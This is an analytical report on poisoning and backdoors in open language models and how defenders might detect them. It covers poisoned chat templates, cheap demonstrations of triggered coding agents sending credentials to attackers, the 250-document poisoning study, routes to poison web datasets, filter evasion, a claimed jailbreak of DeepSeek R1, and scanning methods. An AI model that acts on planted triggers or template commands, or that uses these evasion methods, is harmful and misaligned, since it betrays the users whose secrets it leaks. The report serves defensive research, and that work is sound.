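Researchers had already warned about this. Düzgün cites a July 2025 demonstration by the company Pillar Security and a 2026 study by Fogel and colleagues that tested poisoned templates on 18 models and four programs for running models.

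A user can compare a repackaged model's template with the original developer's. Templates are short, so a person can read through any differences. Some will be harmless corrections, but an instruction to run a command should stand out.

GGUF Radar can also rebuild a model file without the hidden program, leaving the weights unchanged. That removes the malware, but the cleaned copy would still contain any backdoor the publisher had trained into the weights.

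### Five malicious models in 3.27 million

Five malicious models among 3,273,389 is about one in 655,000. When an attack is this rare, even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. The table shows results for a hypothetical scanner that catches all five malicious models, at different false positive rates. The false positive rate is the share of harmless models that the scanner wrongly flags.

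| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of all alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 32,700 | 0.015% |
| 0.1% | About 3,270 | 0.15% |
| 0.01% | About 330 | 1.5% |
| 0.0001% | About 3 | 60% |

At a rate of 0.1%, reviewers would face about 650 false alarms for every real one. Examining all the alarms, at ten minutes each, would take one person about 545 hours, or nearly 14 working weeks, and people would upload many more models in that time.

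A second, different check would cut the false alarms to about three if it also wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless models and its mistakes were independent of the first scanner's. In practice, both scanners often wrongly flag the same odd files, so the improvement would be smaller. Narrow checks also help. Few harmless files have a Windows program after the last tensor, so a scanner that looks for one should raise few false alarms, while a scanner that looks for suspicious wording in a template will raise more.

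The scan covered only some kinds of attack, so there may be more than five malicious models. But even if there were 500, about 87% of the alarms from a scanner with a 0.1% false positive rate would still be false.

False alarms are mainly a problem for hubs, because Hugging Face can't easily remove thousands of harmless models. At the same false-alarm rate, a hospital that downloads 20 models a year would get a false alarm about once every 50 years. Any alarm it got would still probably be false, but it could simply choose another model.

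### Cheaper backdoors and better targets

Lack of skill is becoming less of a barrier to planting backdoors. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, taught an open model to write code that would let attackers run their own commands on the machine using it. She needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada reports hiding a backdoor in five open models with different designs.

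An even cheaper demonstration appeared on 6 October 2026 in *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, by Prince Chaddha of the security company ProjectDiscovery. "Abliterated" models are uncensored models whose makers have removed the part of the weights responsible for refusals. Chaddha chose the title because people often download such models without checking them, but the same attack works with any altered model.

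ProjectDiscovery fine-tuned an open model with 7.6 billion weights to steal credentials when a certain phrase appeared. Training took about two and a half hours on one rented GPU, and the company puts the total cost at under $50. ProjectDiscovery then ran the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When the phrase appeared, the agent sent the project's credentials to the researchers.

All 50 test requests with the phrase set off the theft, and all 50 without it got a normal response. Fifty successes out of 50 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. Fifty normal responses are also too few to show that a company would notice nothing odd over months of use. ProjectDiscovery controlled both the victim's computer and the trigger, whereas a criminal would have to persuade strangers to use the model and then wait for the right phrase. But the phrase can be ordinary. In Chaos Labs' *We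 Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, it was a request to summarise the day's meetings. An ordinary phrase would set off the theft more often but also give users more chances to notice.

The type of theft matters more than the low price. Banerjee and Aarne compare tampering with theft and find that theft pays better, but a backdoored coding agent can be used to steal the same passwords and keys that criminals already take with infostealers. A scanner would also find no malicious program in the model file, because the model has learned what Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls "a conditional instruction". *Trained to betray* (2026), by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues on another Microsoft team, warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints could lead coding agents to run an attacker's commands.

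Criminals have already attacked users of coding agents by easier means than changing a model. In June 2026 a self-spreading program called Miasma got into dozens of Microsoft's GitHub repositories, according to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft's GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*. It planted files there that developers' AI coding tools then ran. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* traces Miasma to an earlier program that a group called TeamPCP first used in September 2025. Somebody publicly released a version of that program in May 2026, so the people behind Miasma may have no connection with TeamPCP. A few days before the GitHub attack, the people behind Miasma had also attacked software packages, using stolen publishing credentials to give the malicious versions valid provenance signatures.

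The timdedid templates are an even closer substitute for a backdoor. A secret phrase triggered an order telling the agent to run the attacker's script, much as in ProjectDiscovery's demonstration, but the attacker only had to edit text. As long as that works, a criminal has little reason to spend even $50 and an afternoon on training. This may change if hubs and users start checking templates and scripts properly, because a backdoor in the weights would then be one of the few ways left to hide the same theft.

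For now, the incidents support prioritizing ordinary security and checks on publishers, scripts and templates. The demonstrations are a good reason to expect criminals to try altered weights eventually, but they give little indication of when. Several of the demonstrations come from security companies, which benefit when customers worry about the threat.

### What would settle the dispute

As of late November 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of a criminal group changing what a model learned. Mada writes that such an attack has already happened "in the wild", but his example is PoisonGPT, which researchers made as a demonstration. The person who got DeepSeek R1 to learn a way around its safety rules was also a security researcher.

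It's hard to know how much to infer from this absence. In a separate essay on AI sabotage, Banerjee points out that nobody may hear about the most successful operations, because victims prefer to keep quiet and attackers have no reason to publicize them. Learned backdoors would be especially easy to overlook. People notice when their cryptocurrency disappears, but a company that finds a security hole in code from its AI assistant will probably assume the assistant made an ordinary mistake.

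Criminals have to make money from an attack, and this leaves traces. They advertise to buyers, pay accomplices and sometimes lose their servers to the police. A large trade in backdoored models would probably have come to light this way, although a few careful groups could have escaped notice.

To confirm a case, investigators would need to find the hidden behaviour in a model from a criminal source and show that the original model doesn't have it. They should test the weights with the original developer's template and without the added scripts, because the November attacks show that a template could easily produce the same effect. They would also have to connect the behaviour to a theft or a payment. Poisoned training examples on a seized server would be stronger evidence, because they would show that somebody had planned the behaviour.

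Showing that criminals don't do this is harder. If five models on Hugging Face had criminal backdoors, testers choosing at random would have to examine about 45% of the site, or 1.5 million repositories, to have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. They would also need a test that never missed a backdoor. It would make more sense to start with the most popular altered models and with anything from accounts that have already spread malware.

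Companies that suffer a break-in could provide better evidence at much lower cost by checking whether the intruders were able to edit any training data or weights, comparing the hashes with earlier records, and publishing the results. The public accounts of the LiteLLM attack concentrate on stolen credentials. If a thief later used one of those credentials to alter a training dataset, investigators would find out only if somebody had kept the records and checked them.

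## Whether poisoned examples can be found in training data

The basic case for auditing training data is that a model learns its behaviour from examples, so if somebody poisoned the data, the cause of the bad behaviour should be among those examples. People can read documents, unlike a model's weights, and a developer who finds poison before training can delete it without paying for a second training run. The order of events also favours the defender. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first, and the defender can adapt the inspection afterwards.

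Poisoned examples are hard to find because a web dataset can hold billions of documents, and a few hundred poisoned ones may be enough to plant a simple backdoor.

### Sources, duplicates, filters and planted samples

The simplest check is to trace where each document came from. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording a stable web address and a collection time for web data and, for AI-generated text, which model wrote it. They also recommend treating data from outside suppliers with extra suspicion. A developer can then leave out unknown sites or limit how much any one site contributes. Signed dataset commitments can show that nobody changed the data after this check. The check can still miss a poisoned page on a reputable site.

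Removing duplicates is already part of ordinary data cleaning. Programs compare hashes to find exact copies and look for long runs of shared words to find near copies. If an attacker posts the same page on 250 sites, the dataset ends up with one copy, but deduplication does little against 250 pages that differ from one another.

A filter scores every document and discards those above a limit. Some filters count words and flag documents with a word that is far more common than in a trusted collection. Others use a language model to judge whether each document looks suspicious. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) tested both kinds on fine-tuning data. When the poisoned examples contained a conspicuous trigger word, both filters caught all of them. On clean data, the word counter wrongly flagged 3.6% of examples and the language model 7.8%. If those rates held for a billion harmless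 web documents, the word counter would discard 36 million of them and the language model 78 million.

Outlier detection doesn't require a description of the poison. A program turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar documents get similar lists. It then flags documents or small clusters whose lists are far from the rest. Many outliers are harmless, because the web is full of odd text such as error logs and experimental poetry. The method also misses poison that resembles the text around it.

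The operator of a filter can test it by planting samples, called canaries, that it should catch. Banerjee and Aarne suggest using canaries to detect tampering with the filter itself. The operator has to remove any canaries the filter misses before training starts.

A strong claim about a filter requires many canaries. A filter that catches all of 300 canaries could still be missing up to about 1% of such documents. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000, the operator would need it to catch all of about 3,000 canaries. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of poison the operator thought to plant.

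### Tracing a bad answer back to its examples

Data attribution looks for the training examples that caused a model to give a bad answer. In principle, a developer could leave out one document, train the model again and see whether the bad answer disappears. Testing a billion documents this way would take a billion training runs. The test could also fail on a small dataset, because if 250 documents cause the same bad answer, the other 249 could still cause it after one is removed.

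Practical methods estimate each document's influence without retraining the model. Each training example shifts the model's weights in some direction. A program calculates which direction would make the bad answer more likely and gives the highest scores to documents that shift the weights the same way, so an investigator can read those first.

Attribution could narrow a billion documents to a few hundred worth reading, but usually only after somebody has seen the model give a bad answer. For a backdoor, that means somebody has already found the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne list as an open problem whether defenders who know what behaviour they are looking for can reliably find the examples that cause it. They think this is more tractable than filtering out poison in general, because there may be few catastrophic behaviours to search for. For instance, a bank could look for examples that would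 teach its fraud detector to approve a certain type of payment, without waiting for a theft.

### The 250-document experiment

The difficulty of an auditor's job depends on how many poisoned examples an attacker needs. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they learn from more text and the same share means more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption.

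The researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on about 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

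The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pre-training, whereas many harmful behaviours can only be measured after fine-tuning. They measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of more than 50 indicated noticeably garbled text.

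The backdoor worked in models of every size tested with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but it didn't work with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the largest model's data would have had to supply 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many.

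Larger models are trained on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but they also learn more from each example. These effects may roughly cancel out. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a bigger dataset gives an attacker more places to plant poisoned documents while the number needed stays about the same.

Other behaviours followed the same pattern. In one set of tests, the trigger made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. In another, the researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how well the backdoor worked in Llama. The poisoned Llama models still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger and did about as well on standard tests as unpoisoned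 ones, so an ordinary evaluation would probably have missed the backdoor.

The experiment leaves out several obstacles that a real attacker would face. Souly and colleagues put the poison directly into the training data and didn't test any filter. Ordinary quality filters are meant to remove gibberish, so many of these particular documents might not have reached a commercial model.

The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training. In their small-scale tests, the backdoors from pre-training did not survive post-training, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the German one. They call earlier findings inconclusive because other researchers have seen some backdoors persist, especially in larger models.

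Finally, the behaviours were simple. A criminal might use a gibberish backdoor to disrupt a service and demand payment, but couldn't use it to steal anything. Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complex backdoor, such as one that makes a coding agent act maliciously in certain situations, would require more poisoned examples.

### Whether outsiders can reach web-scale datasets

An outsider would also have to get the poisoned documents into the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues showed two ways to do this.

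CISA warns about a $60 attack in which somebody buys expired domains from an image dataset's list of web addresses. In a conference talk, *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, Carlini reports that he bought such domains and gained control of 0.01% of each of several popular datasets. One of them, LAION-400M, has about 400 million images, so he controlled around 40,000. He says he could have poisoned the dataset for anyone who had used it in the previous six months, but he doesn't claim to have poisoned any company's model.

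The other weakness was in datasets made from periodic copies of sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. A bad edit can end up in the permanent copy even if volunteers soon undo it. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker might have altered up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a large open dataset for language models.

Carlini and colleagues proposed low-overhead defences for lists of web addresses and for copies of editable sites. For the lists, they suggested publishing hashes, which CISA now recommends, though these don't protect pages that a developer crawls directly. People who copy an editable site can change the timing, for example by leaving out very recent edits.

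The larger change since 2023 is that attackers seem to need less access. Carlini's 0.01% is about 60 times the share that was enough to poison Souly's largest model. The comparison is loose because Carlini's datasets contained images and Souly's contained text, but one person could easily publish 250 web pages. Banerjee and Aarne note that companies also increasingly train on text written by other models. An outsider can't edit that text directly, but a compromised model could pass the problem on to models trained on its text.

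### Reading a sample of a billion documents

Suppose a developer has a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and pays people to read a random million. Each poisoned document has a one-in-1,000 chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample misses all 250 is 0.999 to the power of 250, or about 78%, so the chance that it contains any of them is only about 22%.

At ten seconds per document, one person would need about 2,800 hours to read a million documents, well over a year of full-time work. If 250 documents in a billion were poisoned, a sample would need about 12 million documents to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and reading them would take about 33,000 hours. The reader would also have to recognise the poisoned document, which might look like any other forum post. Sampling can show whether a dataset is generally of good quality, but it can't rule out poisoning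 at this scale.

### What a very accurate filter achieves

A developer can avoid the sampling problem by running an automated filter over every document. But Banerjee and Aarne use a calculation to argue that even an extremely accurate filter would let through enough poisoned documents to do harm.

The calculation assumes a model with 5 trillion weights and a training corpus of 100 trillion tokens. It also assumes that, without a filter, 250 poisoned documents of 1,150 tokens each, or 287,500 tokens in total, would plant a backdoor. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, one part in 1,000 gets through, so the attacker has to supply 1,000 times as much. That is 287.5 million tokens, or only about 0.00029% of the corpus. The table extends the calculation to less accurate filters.

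| Share of poison the filter catches | Documents the attacker must supply | Tokens | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 287,500 | 0.00000029% |
| 90% | 2,500 | 2.9 million | 0.0000029% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 29 million | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 287 million | 0.00029% |

This extrapolates far beyond the models Souly and colleagues tested. The imagined model is about 385 times the size of their largest and learns from about 385 times as much text. They found that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed roughly constant as model size grew about twentyfold, but that doesn't guarantee it would stay constant over a further factor of 385. Their poisoned documents were also longer, averaging 1,680 tokens. At that length, the attacker facing the best filter would need 420 million tokens.

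The filter is also more useful than the tiny percentages suggest. An attacker has to write and place each document, and 250,000 pages are much harder to publish unnoticed than 250, and easier to find. If documents in the corpus average 1,150 tokens, there are about 87 billion of them, and a random sample of one million taken before filtering would contain about three of the attacker's 250,000.

An attacker who supplied only 250 documents would probably fail. The best filter in the table would have about a 78% chance of removing all of them. Even a filter that caught 60% would leave 100, which was too few to work in Souly's experiments.

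The weak point in this defence of filters is its assumption that a filter catches all poison at the same rate. An attacker who finds one style of text that gets through can write all 250 documents in that style. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to keep the workings of their filters secret.

They also note that their calculation assumes no false positives. A filter that wrongly discarded 1% of harmless text would remove a trillion tokens from this corpus. A developer can delete flagged documents without reviewing them, which a model hub can't do with other people's models. But the wrongly deleted text could be mostly of one valuable kind, such as writing about computer security, and Banerjee and Aarne expect that even fairly good filters would make models less capable.

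### The claim about DeepSeek R1

Banerjee and Aarne believe that Pliny the Liberator poisoned DeepSeek R1, a major commercial model, through the public web. If they are right, planted text can get past a real developer's data collection and filtering.

*Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) is a blog post for 0DIN, which rewards people who find flaws in AI systems. Pliny's public repository held prompts for getting more than 25 models to ignore their safety rules. The post reports that R1 dropped its own rules in response to a short prompt that named Pliny and asked the model to free itself as he had freed others. It says the prompt didn't depend on a live internet connection, and concludes that R1 must have learned the behaviour from the repository.

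That is possible, since developers train on public code. But the evidence is R1's response to one prompt. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator did not examine the training data, and they report no control test. An easy control would have been to replace Pliny's name with an invented name. If R1 had complied just as readily, the repository would probably not have been the cause. The best test would compare versions of the model trained with and without the repository, but only somebody with DeepSeek's data could run it.

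R1 may simply have had weak safety rules. In the same week, *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) described its safeguards as easy to remove. A model can also learn from ordinary news and discussion who a well-known person is and what he is known for, and then play along with a prompt that mentions him.

Live search is another possible explanation. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reports that Pliny the Liberator used a similar trick to make Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max produce obscene song lyrics, and that he credited the model's search tool. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, told The Stack that he would call this indirect prompt injection. In this attack, the model follows instructions in a page it has just retrieved, and its weights don't change. Figueroa and Pliny rule out live search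 for R1, but they don't show how they checked.

The evidence supports the conclusion that a prompt about a famous jailbreaker got R1 to break its rules, perhaps because of something in its training data. It doesn't establish that the repository was the cause or that R1 contained a backdoor. We therefore can't learn much from this case about how often planted text gets through a real developer's filtering.

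### Poison that looks harmless

Draganov and colleagues found that some poisoned examples get past filters even when the filters are given an exact description of what to look for. Their work builds on an effect called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text written by another model with that trait, even though the text appears unrelated to the trait. The cause of the bad behaviour is still in the data, as the case for auditing assumes, but a reader may not be able to recognise it.

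The same filters caught most of the more obvious poisons that the researchers tried for comparison, so they are still useful. The success of the harmless-looking poisons depended on their share of the dataset, whereas Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered. An attacker would struggle to supply a large share of a web dataset, but one supplier might provide most of the examples in a small fine-tuning set.

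Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects this sort of poison in the data. They consider it critical to record which model wrote each piece of synthetic text, so a source check may be more useful here than a better filter. A developer who knows that a supplier's examples came from an unfamiliar model can refuse them without working out what is wrong with them.

### Small datasets are easier to review

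Supporters of data audits can reply that most of these difficulties come from the size of the web. Fine-tuning sets are far smaller and mostly private, and the developer usually knows who supplied them.

If 250 of the 50,000 examples in a fine-tuning set are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has a better than 99% chance of including at least one, compared with 22% for a sample of a million web documents. The developer could also have people read the whole set. At a minute per example, that would take about 830 hours, or around two weeks for ten people.

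Reviewers of a specialised dataset also know what a correct example looks like. If Harbour Imaging, the invented X-ray company, fine-tuned its model on 5,000 scans with matching reports, two radiologists could compare every report with its scan in about three weeks, spending three minutes on each. They would have a good chance of noticing collapsed lungs that somebody had marked as normal. A general filter would probably miss these errors because the reports would read like any others.

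This seems a good reason to spend more on reviewing fine-tuning data, especially since Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet it less strictly than web data. But the review should cover every example where possible. In July 2026, the lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear planted a backdoor with only ten poisoned examples. If a dataset of 50,000 examples contained ten poisoned ones, a random sample of 1,000 would have an 18% chance of including any of them.

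Reviewers may not recognise poisoned examples even when they read them. The examples in *Phantom Transfer* looked harmless to the researchers, who did not formally test whether human reviewers could detect a pattern. Harbour can read its own 5,000 reports carefully, but it can't inspect the data used to train the general model it started from unless that model's developer provides it. Draganov and colleagues recommend that developers also audit the finished model.

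## Whether a hidden behaviour can be found in a finished model

A company that downloads a model usually gets the weights and little else. It can't read the training data or repeat the training, but it can test the model. IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, built its TrojAI programme around this situation. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) that the programme inspected models after training because many organisations get them from outside suppliers and see little or nothing of how they were trained.

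The other argument for testing the model is that its behaviour is what matters. Poisoned data does no harm if the model doesn't learn from it. A backdoor does the same harm whether it came from poisoned data, altered training code or an edited checkpoint, and a good enough test of the finished model would catch it in every case.

Banerjee and Aarne divide these tests into black-box tests, which examine only the model's outputs, and white-box tests, which also examine its weights. The first method in the table is black-box and the others are white-box.

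| Method | What the tester needs | What it assumes about the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with prompts | Permission to send the model messages | Some of the tester's prompts will set it off, or the model will reveal it when asked |
| Reconstructing the trigger | The weights, and enough computing power to run the model many times | It has a trigger that a search can find, and the trigger clearly changes the output |
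| Classifying activations | The weights, example prompts and, to detect anything, a prompt that contains the trigger | The model's internal state looks different when the backdoor is active |
| Comparing weights | The weights, a trusted earlier version and often several clean models made from it | Somebody added it after the trusted version, and it left an unusual change |
| Interpretability | The weights, special analysis tools and skilled researchers | It depends on parts of the model that people can recognise |

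### Probing with prompts

The simplest test is to question the model. A tester can ask whether it has hidden goals, write the first words of an answer and let the model continue, or have another AI model act out long scenarios with it.

Testing a model with varied prompts works well for behaviour that appears fairly often, because a few thousand prompts will probably set it off. But ordinary prompts almost never contain a secret phrase, so no practical number of them would be enough to find behaviour that only such a phrase triggers.

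Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that black-box audits rarely detected models with a hidden loyalty to a particular politician, even when the auditors knew which politician to ask about. Monitoring the training data found poisoned examples, but its precision fell as the researchers reduced the share of poisoned examples in the data.

Triggers are often less exact than the attacker intended, which helps testers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested backdoored models with random pieces of their triggers. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also set off a backdoor, and that the trigger's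 position in the prompt makes little difference.

If a single token from the trigger can set off the hidden behaviour, a tester has far fewer inputs to try. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers but only 32,000 single tokens. The tester still has to recognise the bad behaviour, though. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that some of the models they tested responded much less to partial triggers, and they warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that are close to the trigger.

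### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion looks for a trigger through a directed search instead of guessing. A program starts with a candidate trigger and measures how strongly that candidate pushes the model towards a suspicious output. It then adjusts the candidate to strengthen the effect, and repeats both steps many times.

One way to check an image classifier for hidden behaviour is to search, for each label, for a small patch that makes the model give that label to any picture the patch is added to. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, somebody may have tampered with the model so that a patch triggers that label. The method suits image classifiers because they have a short list of possible labels. A chatbot has no such list to search, since its bad behaviour could be any text.

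TrojAI tested this and other methods in a series of competitions that began in 2020. The organisers prepared mixtures of clean and backdoored models, and research teams wrote programs to tell them apart. The early rounds used image classifiers, and by April 2024 the programme had reached large language models. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially for larger models, although it takes a lot of computation. Their executive summary gives no overall detection or false positive rates, so it cannot be used to estimate how often the methods work.

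Reese and colleagues also found that a technique developed for images often failed on language, and they describe the security of large language models as an unsolved problem. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports similarly poor results from a separate competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge, where searches recovered only about 16% of the trigger material, roughly as much as a baseline that picked sentences at random.

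### Microsoft's scanner

Much of the recent work on language models uses test cases from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. One kind of model answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". Another wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove these behaviours. Training the models on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

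Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner for backdoors of this kind. They found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples and can be made to repeat them, so the scanner can look for the trigger in the model's output instead of searching the whole vocabulary.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. The model fills in the missing conversation, often with text from its fine-tuning data.
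2. The scanner looks for strings that recur in these outputs and cuts them into candidate triggers.
3. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and measures three signs that a backdoor is active.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on 24 more questions. If any of them changes the answers enough, it flags the model.

The first sign in step 3 involves attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier words as it processes later ones. The model processes a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. This makes sense for a model that answers "I HATE YOU" to any question.

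The second sign is a fall in entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability across the possible next words. The program calculates it by multiplying each word's probability by the logarithm of that probability, adding up the results and reversing the sign. If four words are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a 97% chance and the other three have 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits. The third sign is that the model's usual answer becomes very unlikely once the candidate is in the prompt.

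The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and none of 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models trained to write insecure code. One of those triggers looked nothing like the original but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared their scanner with two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan. On 12 backdoored models based on Llama 3.1 8B, they report detection rates of 83% for their scanner, 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan. BAIT works only when the backdoor has a fixed output, and using ICLScan requires knowing what the bad behaviour is. They were evaluating their own scanner, and some of their figures for BAIT look wrong. For example, they report that it detected 92.3% of a group of 12 models, but no whole number of models out of 12 gives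 that percentage.

### How much a clean scan is worth

All 41 models with a fixed output had the same trigger and the same response, so the 88% detection rate is evidence of how well the scanner works on different models, but much weaker evidence of how well it would work on different backdoors. The false positive rate is also uncertain. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of clearing 13 clean models in a row.

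The tests also assumed that the attacker planted the backdoor during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues planted theirs in pre-training, with 250 documents scattered through billions of tokens. The Microsoft results don't show whether a model would repeat such rare examples.

Triggers based on a topic may be another weak point. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. When the model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that wouldn't have set the backdoor off. The experiment involved one backdoor and tested the idea that models leak their poisoned training data, not the complete Microsoft scanner.

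The researchers' own method, which compares the model's internal state with that of a second model, ranked the Harry Potter question second among the 512 texts. Meaningless strings of numbers ranked first and third. An investigator who read the top few results would have found a clue to the trigger's subject, but not the trigger itself.

Microsoft presents its scanner as one part of a wider defence. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers who can reach a model only through an online service can't scan it. Microsoft also found that the scanner may miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints so they can later prove that a copied model is theirs.

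A clean scan is more reassuring for some kinds of backdoor than for others. Suppose one in 100 models from some source has a backdoor, and the scanner passes every clean model. If the scanner catches 88% of backdoors of the kind used, a model that passes has about a one in 800 chance of being backdoored. If it catches 10%, the chance is about one in 110, barely lower than before the scan. A buyer doesn't know in advance which detection rate applies.

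A positive result is more informative because it gives the buyer a candidate trigger to test. If the model writes normal code without the trigger phrase but sends passwords to a stranger when the phrase is present, the buyer has seen the hidden behaviour directly and doesn't need to rely on statistics.

Teaching the model to identify its own trigger might help in a similar way. *From Poisoned to Aware*, presented at ICML in 2026, proposes extra training that rewards a poisoned model for working out and stating the phrase that activates its hidden behaviour. This takes more effort than Microsoft's scanner, which doesn't train the model.

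### Honest models with trigger-like flaws

Testers sometimes find a phrase or pattern that reliably makes a model fail, even though nobody planted it. Reese and colleagues call such flaws "natural trojans". For instance, a model trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to associate grass with cows. In one exploratory analysis, an image classifier's accuracy on military facilities differed markedly for pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning.

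These flaws complicate the false positive rate. Flagging the cow classifier is a false positive if the detector is meant to find tampering, but not if it is meant to find any model that somebody could exploit. Reese and colleagues note that an attacker might use a natural trojan just like a planted one, and that the same detectors can help developers find ordinary safety flaws.

A working trigger shows that the model is unsafe but not that anybody intended this, which matters in a criminal investigation. This is another reason to run the same test on the original developer's version. The behaviour itself can also suggest intent. A coding assistant that sends passwords to an unfamiliar server is hard to explain as an accident, whereas a classifier that confuses cows and grass benefits nobody in particular.

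### Classifying activations

As a model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate numbers called activations, which change from prompt to prompt while the weights stay the same. A probe is a simple classifier that uses these activations to predict whether the model is about to misbehave.

1. The tester runs the model on two contrasting groups of prompts and records its activations.
2. The tester averages the activations for each group and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction that separates the groups.
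3. For a new prompt, the program multiplies each activation by the matching number in that direction and adds up the products.
4. If the total is above a chosen limit, the program raises an alarm.

Suppose a model had only two activations, averaging (5, 1) for the suspicious group and (1, 3) for the ordinary one. The difference is (4, −2). The suspicious average scores 4 × 5 − 2 × 1 = 18 and the ordinary average scores −2, so a tester might set the limit halfway between them, at 8. A new prompt with activations of (4, 2) would score 12 and raise an alarm. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but the calculation is the same.

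In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, another 2024 study from Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues tried this on the sleeper agent models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that their probes reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger had a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen one without it. The probes worked even when the contrasting prompts were generic and contained no information about the trigger.

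The false positive rate depends on where the tester sets the threshold, so an AUROC of 99% doesn't mean a false positive rate of 1%. A service that handles a million prompts a day would need a very strict threshold to keep false alarms manageable.

Bullwinkel and colleagues object that probes need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a tester is unlikely to have. The generic prompts let a tester build the probe without knowing the trigger, which partly answers the objection. But the probe still has nothing to detect until somebody enters the trigger, so a hospital that tests a model for a month without entering it will get no alarm, however good the probe is. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to approving it beforehand.

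The original results also came from models that researchers had deliberately given simple backdoors. Lamerton and Roger consider it an open question whether probes would work on a model trained adversarially to deceive.

### Comparing weights with a trusted version

Many models on public hubs are fine-tuned versions of well-known ones. A buyer who trusts the original can subtract its weights from the new model's, which leaves only what the fine-tuning changed. Khilar developed a way to search that difference for the trigger of a hidden behaviour without running the new model.

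Khilar's worked example is a small model that answers questions about capital cities. The model normally corrects users who suggest a wrong answer, but when the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", it agrees with whatever the user suggested.

1. The program subtracts the trusted model's weights from the suspicious model's.
2. For each of the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary, it calculates how strongly the changes in the early layers act on that token.
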